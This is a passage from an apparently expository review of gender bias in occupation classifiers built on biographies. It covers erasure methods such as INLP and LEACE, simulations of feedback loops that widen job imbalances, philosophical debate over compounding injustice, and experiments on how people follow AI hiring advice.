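Linear erasure edits the numbers that represent each biography and leaves the language model's training unchanged. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative null-space projection. They train a linear classifier to guess gender from these numbers by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. Then they subtract from each biography's numbers only the part that the classifier uses.

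Suppose two numbers, (2, 1), represent a biography, and the gender classifier has learned the weights (0.6, 0.8). The biography's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting the score times the weights from the biography leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Every other biography also scores 0 after the same step, so this gender classifier can no longer tell them apart.

A new gender classifier trained on what is left can usually still predict gender to some extent, using other weights. So the researchers subtracted that part as well and repeated the process until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the more common gender. They used 300 rounds for BERT representations. Finally, they retrained the last layer, which predicts the occupation.

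For BERT, the root mean square gap fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With word embeddings, summed for each biography rather than averaged, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell from 0.90 to 0.43, even though the names and pronouns were still in the text. Scrubbing had lowered it only to 0.71 in the earlier study. The bag of words did best on accuracy, which rose from 78.2% to 80.1% as the gap fell from 20.3 to 12.4 points.

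*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the earlier method, and changes the rest of the representation less. *LEACE* (2023) then proved that a projection prevents every linear classifier from beating a constant guess at gender if, and only if, it gives women's and men's representations the same average.

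The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change. It rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the one direction in which the averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. On BERT representations of the biographies, this cut the gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

But when the researchers retrained the occupation classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered slightly to 78.1% and the gap rose back to 15.8 points, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Erasing gender from the representation evidently did not stop a classifier trained on it from making unequal errors.

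### Why erased gender can come back

One reason is that the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3% on a set of gendered and neutral words, a small neural network still classified 85.0% of them correctly by gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) try to make erasure work against nonlinear classifiers too. Both use the biographies as a benchmark, as does *MUtE* (2026), which combines erasure with counterfactual interventions.

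That cannot be the whole explanation for LEACE, because the occupation classifier there was linear. More fundamentally, LEACE equalises the averages of all women and all men, while the TPR gender gap compares women and men in the same occupation. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that if gender is associated with a label, such as occupation, no edit can hide gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each label without also destroying the linear signal for the label.

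The balanced sample of professors and teachers shows why. About 43% of its women and 58% of its men are professors. If a score averages 1 for professors and 0 for teachers, with no difference between women and men in either occupation, its average is 0.43 for all women and 0.58 for all men, so it still carries information about gender. To make these overall averages equal, an eraser must either raise women's scores above men's within the occupations, by 0.15 on average, or produce a score that no longer separates professors from teachers.

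This is the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. *LEACE* proves that hiding gender from linear classifiers is equivalent to demographic parity for all of them. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that making a classifier oblivious to gender is generally not the same as equal opportunity, so they adapted their method to remove gender differences within occupations. In each round, they trained the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. This may be why their gap stayed low after retraining, although they also removed far more directions than LEACE does.

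He and colleagues built a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each label instead. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. Equalising within each label is the right goal, though it is unclear whether this version would lower the gaps for professors and teachers.

The table sets the methods side by side. All gaps are root mean squares across occupations, in percentage points.

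| Method | Representation | Accuracy before → after | Gap before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Bag of words | 78.8% → 78.5%* | 17.3 → 11.1 | *What's in a Name?* |
| Training penalty | Bag of words | 78.8% → 78.1%* | 17.3 → 16.5 | *What's in a Name?* |
| Null-space projection | Bag of words | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 | Ravfogel and colleagues |
| Null-space projection | Word embeddings | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 | Ravfogel and colleagues |
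| Null-space projection | BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | Ravfogel and colleagues |
| LEACE | BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 | *LEACE* |
| LEACE, classifier fitted again | BERT | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 | *LEACE* |

*Average TPR across occupations.

The rows come from different classifiers and slightly different copies of the data, so small differences between them mean little.

### Removing features by hand

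All the erasure methods above need biographies labelled by gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a method that relies on human judgement instead. In a deliberately hard test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The labels therefore matched both profession and gender, with nothing to indicate which the classifier was supposed to learn.

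The classifier mostly learned to detect gender instead of profession. On test data with equal numbers of men and women in both jobs, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. In the worst of the four combinations of gender and job, it got only 24.4% of professions right.

The classifier ran on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. To see what information it used, the researchers applied sparse autoencoders, separate networks that convert a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. A feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as sports, while each of the original numbers usually responds to many.

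The researchers found 67 features that mattered for the classifier's decisions. They read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether it was relevant to the job. They set the 55 features they judged irrelevant to zero, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
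| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data from the start. The retraining used the same one-sided data but, unlike with LEACE, did not bring gender back. Using features also mattered, because removing 55 of the model's raw numbers instead raised accuracy on the worst group only to 41.5%, even though those numbers were chosen with the help of the balanced data.

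Professors and teachers would be a harder test. Few people would doubt that a feature for hospital wards is relevant to nursing, but the person sorting the features would have to decide whether a feature for warmth towards students is evidence of teaching, reflects how people write about women, or both.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to measure each feature's effect on the output. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace these measurements with a regression that keeps only the strongest links between features and needs a single pass through the model for each text. They report comparable performance with substantially less computation on a task where the test data differ from the training data. They tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, over a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M.

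### Which stage to correct

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model such as BERT by training it further on labelled biographies. They disagree about which stage to correct. Correcting the pretrained model would be more efficient if the benefit carried over to every classifier built on it.

Baksi and colleagues argue that bias from pretraining mostly does not carry over to the fine-tuned classifier. Before fine-tuning BERT on scrubbed biographies, they added random noise to its embeddings in one run and replaced all its pretrained weights with random ones in another. The pattern of gender gaps stayed much the same. They conclude that developers should concentrate on the fine-tuning data, and note that Steed and colleagues reached a similar result in 2022. But they also cite Jin and colleagues, who found in 2021 that an extra round of fine-tuning to reduce bias can help in later tasks.

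The experiment with random weights is good evidence that biographies alone can teach a classifier to make unequal errors. It is weaker evidence that pretraining is harmless, because a targeted correction might work where random noise failed. When Baksi and colleagues also deleted the proxy words, the gaps almost vanished in the model without pretraining but only shrank in the pretrained one, so what BERT learned earlier does seem to matter once the biographies are cleaner. The LEACE result is another reason to check the finished classifier, since one more round of fitting undid most of the correction.

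The advice to fix the fine-tuning data does not apply when someone simply asks a language model for a person's occupation, as An and colleagues did. The model has not been fine-tuned on biographies, so any bias must come from its earlier training, which now has several stages. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows one open model through the stages after pretraining and compares the share of women among the workers in the model's stories with official US figures for 15 occupations.

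People who use such a model can still try to correct its answers. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* compares several ways of doing this on Llama-3.1, which started with 72.4% accuracy and a root mean square gap of 28.5 points. Auto-Debias and prefix prompting hardly changed the gap, while self-debiasing lowered it to 25.9 points and raised accuracy to 76.5%. The paper reports a significantly stronger effect for its own method, which leaves the prompt unchanged. DDP reached 77.1% accuracy, more than Auto-Debias, prefix prompting or self-debiasing, but widened the gap to 30.4 points. A developer who chose among these four methods by accuracy alone would have picked the one with the most unequal errors.

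## Proof and simulation: how unequal errors could widen job imbalances

When recruiters choose only from people a classifier has correctly identified, a TPR gender gap affects both whom they find and whom they hire. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that if one gender is a minority in an occupation and has the lower TPR there, its share of the correctly identified people is smaller than its share of the occupation, an effect they describe as compounding the imbalance.

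The proof needs little more than counting. Take an occupation of N people in which women's share is π. The classifier finds N × π × TPR(women) of the women and N × (1 − π) × TPR(men) of the men. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a correctly identified person is a woman:

new odds = π / (1 − π) × TPR(women) / TPR(men)

The first fraction is the odds in the occupation as a whole. If women have the lower TPR, the second fraction is below 1, so the odds and women's share both fall.

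A lower TPR shrinks a group's share whether or not the group is a minority. The minority condition only ensures that this change makes the imbalance worse. If women were 80% of an occupation and had the lower TPR, their share of the people the classifier found would fall from 80% towards an even split.

In the paper's example, women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, and the bag-of-words classifier correctly identifies 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male surgeons. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would identify about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would be only 11.6% of the surgeons identified.

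The imbalances are milder for professors and teachers. The invented classifier finds 80% of women professors and 92% of men professors, but 92% of women teachers and 80% of men teachers. It would lower women's share of professors from 45% to 42% and men's share of teachers from 40% to 37%.

### Repeating the selection

If the people found in one round become the candidates for the next, each round again multiplies the odds that a candidate is a woman by the ratio of women's TPR to men's. For surgeons, that ratio is 54.5 / 71, or about 0.77. In a hypothetical case where the ratio stays fixed, women's share would fall from 14.6% to about 4.4% after five rounds.

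In De-Arteaga and colleagues' own simulation, the gap changes between rounds. They fitted a straight line relating the neural network's TPR gender gap in each occupation to the share of women in it, then used the line to predict each round's gap from the current share. As a minority's share shrinks, the predicted gap widens, which makes the share shrink faster. They ran this for ten rounds from several starting shares, and the imbalances grew. A gap of 20 points could mean rates of 60% and 80% or of 70% and 90%, which have different ratios, so they plotted a band of results instead of a single line.

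(The printed formula for the update adds the gap where the paper's own definition requires subtracting it. Taken literally, it would make a disadvantaged minority grow, so this is presumably a misprint.)

The straight line is the weakest part of the simulation. It comes from comparing different occupations at one time, but the simulation uses it to predict what happens to one occupation as its share of women changes. The two relationships could be quite different. When Baksi and colleagues evened out the shares, the TPR ratios hardly changed, which suggests that the gap does not simply follow the share.

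### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulation also has no new entrants, although new people qualify for real professions every year. With the surgeons' rates, only about 161 of the original 1,000 would be left after five rounds, seven of them women.

The model also leaves out other ways to get a job. In practice, some surgeons are hired through colleagues or apply directly, and a human reviewer may correct some of the classifier's mistakes.

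The table shows how changing these assumptions affects women's share of surgeons. All four columns are illustrations that start from the paper's surgeon figures. In the second column, the TPR gap grows in proportion to the imbalance, from zero at an even split, while men's TPR stays at 71%. The TPRs are fixed in the last two columns. In one, half of each round's places go to people chosen without the classifier, in proportion to the current pool. In the other, half go to newcomers, of whom 14.6% are women.

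| Round | Fixed TPRs | Growing gap | Half chosen another way | Half newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 8.9% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 6.7% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 4.9% | 9.4% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 8.4% | 12.1% |

Other routes into the job only slow the decline in women's share, but with newcomers it settles at about 12%. That is still a loss for women, though much smaller than in the first two columns. This result depends on the share of women among newcomers staying the same. If women see few women surgeons and choose another specialty, the decline could continue.

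Using one classifier everywhere also widens the imbalance. Suppose hospitals use two classifiers, each with the TPRs for surgeons, that make independent mistakes, and a surgeon needs only one of them to classify her or him correctly. Together they identify 79% of the women and 92% of the men, and women's share after one round is 12.9%, compared with 11.6% under a single classifier. If both make the same mistakes, the second identifies no additional surgeons and women's share remains 11.6%.

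The theorem covers only people who are labelled correctly, but a recruiter also sees those who are labelled wrongly. Among the professors and teachers in the biographies, the invented classifier's false positives would make little difference to the list of professors. On the list of teachers, they would lower men's share further, from 37% to 35%, and more than half of the people listed would be professors. False positives might hide the problem for surgeons, because most nurses are women, and mislabelling even a small percentage of nurses as surgeons could add many women to the list without helping any woman surgeon.

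In the simulation, only the people found in each round stay in the pool, whereas real people who get a job usually leave the pool of job seekers. The simulation therefore fits a career ladder, where someone has to pass one stage to be considered for the next, better than it fits repeated hiring for the same kind of post. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention the "leaky pipeline", which is a problem of this kind.

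### Later models of feedback

The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) asserts that automated hiring tools used by Amazon and others create runaway feedback, because biased hiring decisions become training data for the next version of the tool. The mechanism is plausible, but the chapter does not measure its effect.

In *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2022) simulated a labour market with a steady supply of new job seekers. An employment agency uses predictions of who will find work soon to decide who gets help with their skills. It updates its model as new data come in. One group of job seekers starts with lower average skills.

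In the run described in detail, the skill gap between the groups shrank and then levelled off. When the agency's model used group membership, the gap narrowed under all four ways of distributing help, but never to zero. When the model ignored group membership, the gap mostly stayed the same.

The improvement harmed some individuals. In a labour market without bias, about 10–20% of the people the model rated as having poor prospects actually had good ones and were misrated only because of their group. In a biased market, the percentage was about twice as high.

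This weakens the case that feedback must keep widening imbalances, but people with poor ratings in this simulation usually get help, while a surgeon whom a classifier fails to identify gets none. Scher and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, also used synthetic data and assumed there were enough jobs for everyone with the skills.

A classifier's output can also feed back through the labels in its training data, for example if a website filed Anna Keller under "teacher" and a developer later used that entry as a correct answer. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' simulation, the classifier instead changes who the candidates are. Pagan and Baumann (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five kinds of loop by the part of the decision process that the decision affects.

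Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied this second kind. Suppose a training set contains photographs of women who are doctors or nurses, nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A classifier that always picks the likelier label calls every new woman a nurse, and its labels make the next training set more lopsided. A classifier that says "nurse" at random two thirds of the time makes more mistakes but keeps the proportions stable.

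They proved a limit on how much the bias can grow. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data. If each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model, the total exaggeration is at most δ × (m + k) / m, provided δ does not grow as the dataset does. The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples, and 5δ if they label a fifth.

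How useful that limit is depends on δ. In one experiment, a model labelled people in photographs as male or female. For activities where about 70% of people were female according to the original labels, the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, this rose to 95% when humans supplied half of the new labels and to 97% when they supplied a fifth. The labels for activities associated with men became more male in the same way. But in another experiment, where half the images were of dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

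Neither experiment involved hiring, but they suggest that a developer should measure how much the first model exaggerates before retraining on its output, and should keep collecting labels from people.

Evidence on current hiring tools is also indirect. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated résumé screening in 24 occupations and found that language models favoured résumés they had written themselves. It predicts that the dominant model's style could become locked in over repeated hiring cycles. This preference concerns writing style rather than gender.

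Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, each selection changes the population, and disparities can disappear in the long term under simple investment policies that cost the decision-maker little. They also cite earlier results in which imposing a fairness rule at each step made long-run disparities worse. An employer therefore could not assume that equal true positive rates today will lead to equal shares later.

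These results support a limited version of the prediction. The theorem proves that unequal TPRs reduce the lower-TPR group's share of the people found in any single round. Whether that loss accumulates over later rounds depends on who enters the occupation and how else they can get hired, which a classifier's error rates don't measure.

### When a wider imbalance is an injustice

An imbalance can grow without anyone being wronged. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore claim that if past discrimination caused the imbalance, a classifier that widens it compounds an injustice. They take this idea from Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Her *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) draws on a 1969 case in which a US court prohibited a seniority system that kept African-American workers out of a company's better-paid jobs.

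According to *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020), someone compounds an injustice by using it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off. The paper gives the example of a life insurer that charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. The insurer did not cause the abuse, but the higher price adds a financial cost to it. An employer who rejects an applicant for poor skills also compounds an injustice if the applicant's skills are poor because their school was unfairly underfunded.

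This gives the insurer and the employer a reason to decide differently, though other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman accepts that in hiring, this reason may help only candidates who fall slightly short of their competitors.

The surgeons are an easier case than Hellman's examples, in which the insurer's customer really is at higher risk and the job applicant lacks the skills. Hellman therefore has to argue against acting on accurate information. A woman surgeon labelled a physician has the wrong label, and correcting it doesn't require any employer to accept a weaker candidate.

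Showing that injustice caused the original imbalance is harder. Hellman argues that a decision-maker needs only good evidence of this, and that weaker evidence gives a weaker reason against the decision. Women were plausibly excluded from surgery in the past. The theorem applies equally to men teachers, but it is less clear what injustice, if any, explains why there are fewer of them. Hellman does not rule out a similar reason to avoid compounding misfortune, which might apply to them.

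### Objections to Hellman's account

Eidelson (2021) denies in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a parole board uses a personality test to predict violence, and a prisoner does badly on it because of childhood abuse. The board would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it is not exploiting the abuse. He thinks the board owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

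Eidelson's main concern is with future effects. When opportunities follow race or gender, employers learn to use group membership as a proxy for skill, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire the skill, so the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Hellman has replied that the disagreement may come down to different intuitions.

The choice between Hellman's and Eidelson's objections affects how much the simulation matters. Hellman's applies to a single decision about a single woman, whatever happens to the profession afterwards. Eidelson's depends on the decision sustaining or worsening the pattern, so it is stronger if the imbalance grows, as in the first columns of the table, than if newcomers and other routes limit the damage. It also doesn't require a history of injustice, so it is easier to apply to male teachers.

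In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Hellman's examples have a simpler and better explanation, which is a duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. Under that duty, it would not matter whether the earlier injustice was part of the reason for the decision.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, object that Hellman's account is too broad. If injustice explains why crime is concentrated in a neighbourhood, the account would count against sending police to a crime seen on camera there, as well as against patrols based on past crime data. They propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative without the injustice, which is true of the camera footage but often not of the crime data.

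Loi and colleagues developed the test for policing and health care, but it also works well for sorting the evidence in a biography. A description of performing surgery would suggest a surgeon in any society. The word "she" makes "surgeon" less likely only because so few surgeons are women, and if injustice is the reason there are so few, the pronoun fails the test.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) interprets both Hellman's and Eidelson's concerns as concerns about bottlenecks, the narrow points people must pass through to reach an opportunity. This fits the arithmetic above, since a surgeon missed by one hospital's software has less to complain about than one missed by every hospital's software.

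### Lost opportunities and demeaning labels

The theorem concerns what De-Arteaga and colleagues call allocation harms, which are lost opportunities, such as when Anna Keller doesn't appear in a recruiter's search results. A wrong label can also harm people by representing them in a demeaning way. If a university's public website lists Keller as a teacher and her male colleagues as professors, the listing belittles her even if she keeps her job and salary. A male teacher listed as a professor may lose opportunities too, but few people would call his label demeaning.

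The two harms may need different remedies. Hellman thinks explicitly classifying people by sex is more likely to demean them than using a neutral criterion with unequal effects, and sees this as one justification for US law treating explicit classification more strictly. On that view, removing pronouns could make a classifier less demeaning but leave much of the loss of opportunity in place.

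## Experiments in which people saw only the recommendation

The calculations about women surgeons assume that nobody corrects the classifier's mistakes. An employer could instead have the AI system recommend an occupation or a shortlist and let a recruiter follow or override the recommendation. An override is corrective if the recommendation was wrong and detrimental if it was right. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and overriding wrong ones.

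In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) tested how people use AI recommendations for occupations including professor and teacher. Participants saw which biographies the AI had picked but not why, so they could check its picks only against the biographies and their own judgement.

### Picking four biographies out of eight

The researchers repeated the Bias in Bios procedure to collect 397,907 biographies. They trained two classifiers on them, one using logistic regression on a bag of words and the other using a small single-layer neural network. For comparison, they had a program give random advice.

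Each participant saw eight biographies, four from one occupation and four from another that the classifiers often confuse with it, and had to pick the four people who belonged to a named occupation. The pairs were professor and teacher, surgeon and physician, and attorney and paralegal. Each occupation in a pair was the named one for some participants. The four biographies from each occupation described two women and two men, so participants could not do better by assuming, for example, that the women were the teachers.

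The researchers tried to mask names, but pronouns were still visible. In their published example, participants have to identify the teachers. The AI recommends a man with a doctorate in geo-engineering but not a woman who has taught patchwork, quilting and basketry.

The participants were US workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and took part in August and September 2019. Some worked alone, and the others had advice from one of the three sources, which the instructions told them they could disregard. With 200 slates for each of six occupations, eight biographies per slate and four conditions, this makes 38,400 judgements. (The paper also mentions 1,600 tasks per condition, which would make 51,200 judgements, so 1,200 is presumably the right number.)

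Participants had to pick four people, and there were four correct choices, so the share of the correct people they found (the TPR) is also the share of their picks that were correct. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows this accuracy, followed by the TPR gender gap in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap significant at the 1% level.

| Who decided | Professors | Teachers | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
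| People alone | 59%, +2 | 53%, +10* | 61%, −6 |
| Random advice alone | 51%, +4 | 50%, −3 | 51%, −4 |
| People with random advice | 59%, 0 | 54%, +3 | 61%, −13* |
| Neural network alone | 85%, −4 | 86%, +3 | 89%, −7* |
| People with neural network | 70%, −3 | 61%, +2 | 68%, −3 |
| Bag of words alone | 87%, −6 | 87%, +4 | 82%, −16* |
| People with bag of words | 75%, −3 | 74%, +7 | 74%, −16* |

Without advice, people did little better than chance at finding teachers. Both classifiers helped them, but in every occupation people with advice did worse than the classifier alone. A participant who copied the neural network would have found 86% of the teachers, while those who also used their own judgement found 61%. Professional recruiters might contribute more than these participants did.

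### What happened to the gender gaps

When participants worked alone, the share of women teachers they found was 10 percentage points higher than the share of men teachers. This fits the stereotype, because missing a teacher in effect meant taking that person for a professor, and they missed men more often. They showed almost no gap when looking for professors. Both gaps are calculated only from the people participants should have picked, so they do not show whether the professors wrongly picked as teachers were mostly women.

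The gap for teachers was 2 points with the neural network's advice and 7 points with the bag of words' advice, and neither is significant. The classifiers' own gaps on these slates were not significant for professors or teachers either. The bag of words' own gap for professors, −6 points, came close, and by a rough calculation it would have been significant at the more common 5% threshold.

For teachers, the gap was almost as small with random advice, at 3 points, as with the neural network's advice, so the apparent correction of people's bias may not be due to the network. Mixing some random picks into people's own choices should shrink the gap only to about 7 points.

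Chance could explain the rest. Each condition included 400 women and 400 men teachers, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way for a single gap and about 10 points for the difference between two gaps. The fall from 10 points to 2 is within that 10-point margin. The researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero, but not whether the gaps with and without advice differed from each other. A gap singled out for being unusually large will also tend to be smaller in the next group of people, whatever advice they get.

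For surgeons, the advice seems to have made the gap worse, from −6 points for people alone to −16 for people with advice from the bag-of-words classifier, the same as the classifier's own gap. This increase is just outside the margin for chance. But people with random advice had a gap of −13 points, even though the random picks had a gap of only −4. The random advice can hardly have caused so large a gap, so some of the −16 may also come from the participants or from chance.

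According to the paper's text, the neural network had no significant bias in any occupation, but the table marks significant gaps for paralegals (+11 points), physicians (+9) and surgeons (−7). The table is probably right, because gaps of this size would rarely arise by chance in samples this large. The network therefore recognised women more easily as physicians and men more easily as surgeons. This undermines the claim that an unbiased model made people unbiased, though people who used the network still had smaller gaps in these three occupations than the network did.

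Simple copying explains most of the results for the bag-of-words classifier. For teachers, its advice raised people's accuracy from 53% to 74%, which is 62% of the way to the classifier's own 87%. If people had copied its answers 62% of the time and otherwise decided as before, their gender gap would have fallen from 10 points to about 6, which is 62% of the way to the classifier's 4. The observed gap was 7. The same calculation misses the observed gap by about 5 points for physicians and by at most 4 for every other occupation.

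For the neural network, the calculation predicts gaps of about 8 points for teachers and 10 for paralegals, but the observed gaps were 2 and 3, so both predictions were more than 6 points too high. These are the two occupations in which people had a significant gap without advice, so either the network's advice made people less biased or the gaps without advice were large partly by chance.

### How often people followed wrong advice

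When the bag-of-words classifier was wrong about someone in a search for teachers, participants agreed with it 80% of the time. They agreed with the neural network's errors 62% of the time and with errors in random advice 61% of the time. People can reach the same wrong answer without advice, so these figures overstate how much the advice misled them.

Peng and colleagues also report how often people working alone happened to agree with each classifier, which is enough to calculate how often the two made the same mistake. Let *h* and *m* be the shares of right answers from people and from the classifier, and *a* the share of cases in which they agree. Then

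share of cases in which both are wrong = (1 + a − h − m) / 2

For teachers and the bag of words, people alone and the classifier made the same mistake in (1 + 0.526 − 0.53 − 0.87) / 2 = 0.063 of all cases. The classifier is wrong in 13% of cases, so people alone shared 0.063 / 0.13, or about 48%, of its mistakes. The first and last columns of the table are calculated this way from rounded figures and could be off by a few points.

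| Task and advice | Same mistake without advice | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, random | 49% | 61% | 69% |
| Teachers, neural network | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| Teachers, bag of words | 48% | 80% | 82% |
| Professors, random | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| Professors, neural network | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Professors, bag of words | 42% | 70% | 82% |

Wrong advice from the bag-of-words classifier made people more likely to make the same mistake, by about 32 percentage points for teachers and 28 for professors. Wrong advice from the neural network raised the rate by about 12 points for both occupations.

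When looking for teachers, participants followed the bag-of-words classifier's recommendations almost as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so they showed hardly any appropriate reliance. Their accuracy improved because they copied a classifier that was usually right. They were somewhat better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones when looking for professors, especially with the neural network.

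Random advice pulled people towards wrong answers about as strongly as towards right ones. Half of it was right, so the two effects cancelled out and people's accuracy did not fall. In the search for teachers, people followed random picks about as often as those of a neural network that was right 86% of the time, so they evidently could not tell which advice was better.

### Are simpler models easier to believe?

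People followed the bag of words much more often than the neural network, although the two were about equally accurate on professors and teachers. The researchers suggest that a simple model is easier to understand. It gives each word a weight, so people may be able to form an idea of how it works and trust it more.

The experiment gave participants little chance to do this. The interface was the same for everyone and did not show what kind of model had produced the picks, how confident it was or which words had influenced them. Each participant saw only one slate, so they could hardly have learned the patterns in a model's picks. The neural network also had only one layer, which makes it a weak example of a model too complex to understand.

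A more modest version of the idea is that the bag of words picks biographies with telltale words such as "classroom", so someone who reads a recommended biography quickly finds a reason to agree. If so, people without recommendations would probably have chosen the bag of words' biographies more often than the neural network's. But for teachers, they agreed with the bag of words on 52.6% of biographies and with the neural network on 53.1%. The idea remains possible, because a reader might notice a telltale word only after a recommendation draws attention to the biography.

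The participants in each condition could also have differed, because each person could take part in only one. If the people who got advice from the bag-of-words classifier happened to be more compliant, they would have followed it more in all six occupations, which is what happened. The researchers collected the data in two batches with different participants to reduce this risk.

The researchers have released their data, which would allow a better test. On some slates the two classifiers presumably picked the same four people, so participants in both conditions saw identical screens. If participants shown the bag-of-words classifier's recommendations still followed them more often on those slates, the difference would have to come from the participants rather than the model. Schoeffer and colleagues more directly tested the value of understanding by showing people the words behind each recommendation.

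Teams with the bag-of-words model were more accurate than those with the neural network but had larger gender gaps in some occupations. The researchers advise against choosing a less interpretable model just to make decisions less biased. They suggest looking for ways to make people reflect, such as asking them to justify a decision where there is a risk of bias.

### Screening résumés with racially biased advice

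In the biography experiment, the bias came from what the classifiers had learned. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) set the bias themselves by simulating AI advice that favoured candidates of one race. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The 16 jobs included well-paid ones, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were about equally qualified. Names and memberships in student and cultural associations on the résumés indicated race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and never got a recommendation.

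Participants had three places to fill from four qualified people, so they could not choose equal numbers from both groups. The researchers therefore measured how often participants chose two white candidates rather than one.

Each participant made four decisions, always starting with one without AI. The other three came in random order, with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both members of one group and nobody from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models favored white candidates. They used those rates for some participants and reversed them for others.

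| AI advice | Chose a white majority, high-status jobs | Chose a white majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When severely biased advice favoured one group for a high-status job, they chose mostly people from that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. With moderately biased advice, they chose each group at rates not significantly different from the AI's. Participants always completed the task without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected that comparison. However, neutral advice came in random order and gave similar results.

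The recommended candidates were as good as the others, so undecided participants lost nothing by following the AI's advice. When the advice was severely biased, choosing both recommended candidates also guaranteed their group the majority. The 90% figure therefore shows how easily advice can settle a choice between equally good candidates, but it is weak evidence of how often people would accept a worse one. The result is still worrying because choices that look defensible individually can together shut out one group.

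The researchers also discarded 345 of the original 2,300 decisions because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention. They discarded another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group.

Distrust of the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed decisions by only 4 percentage points on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by about 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a bias more easily when they already know about it.

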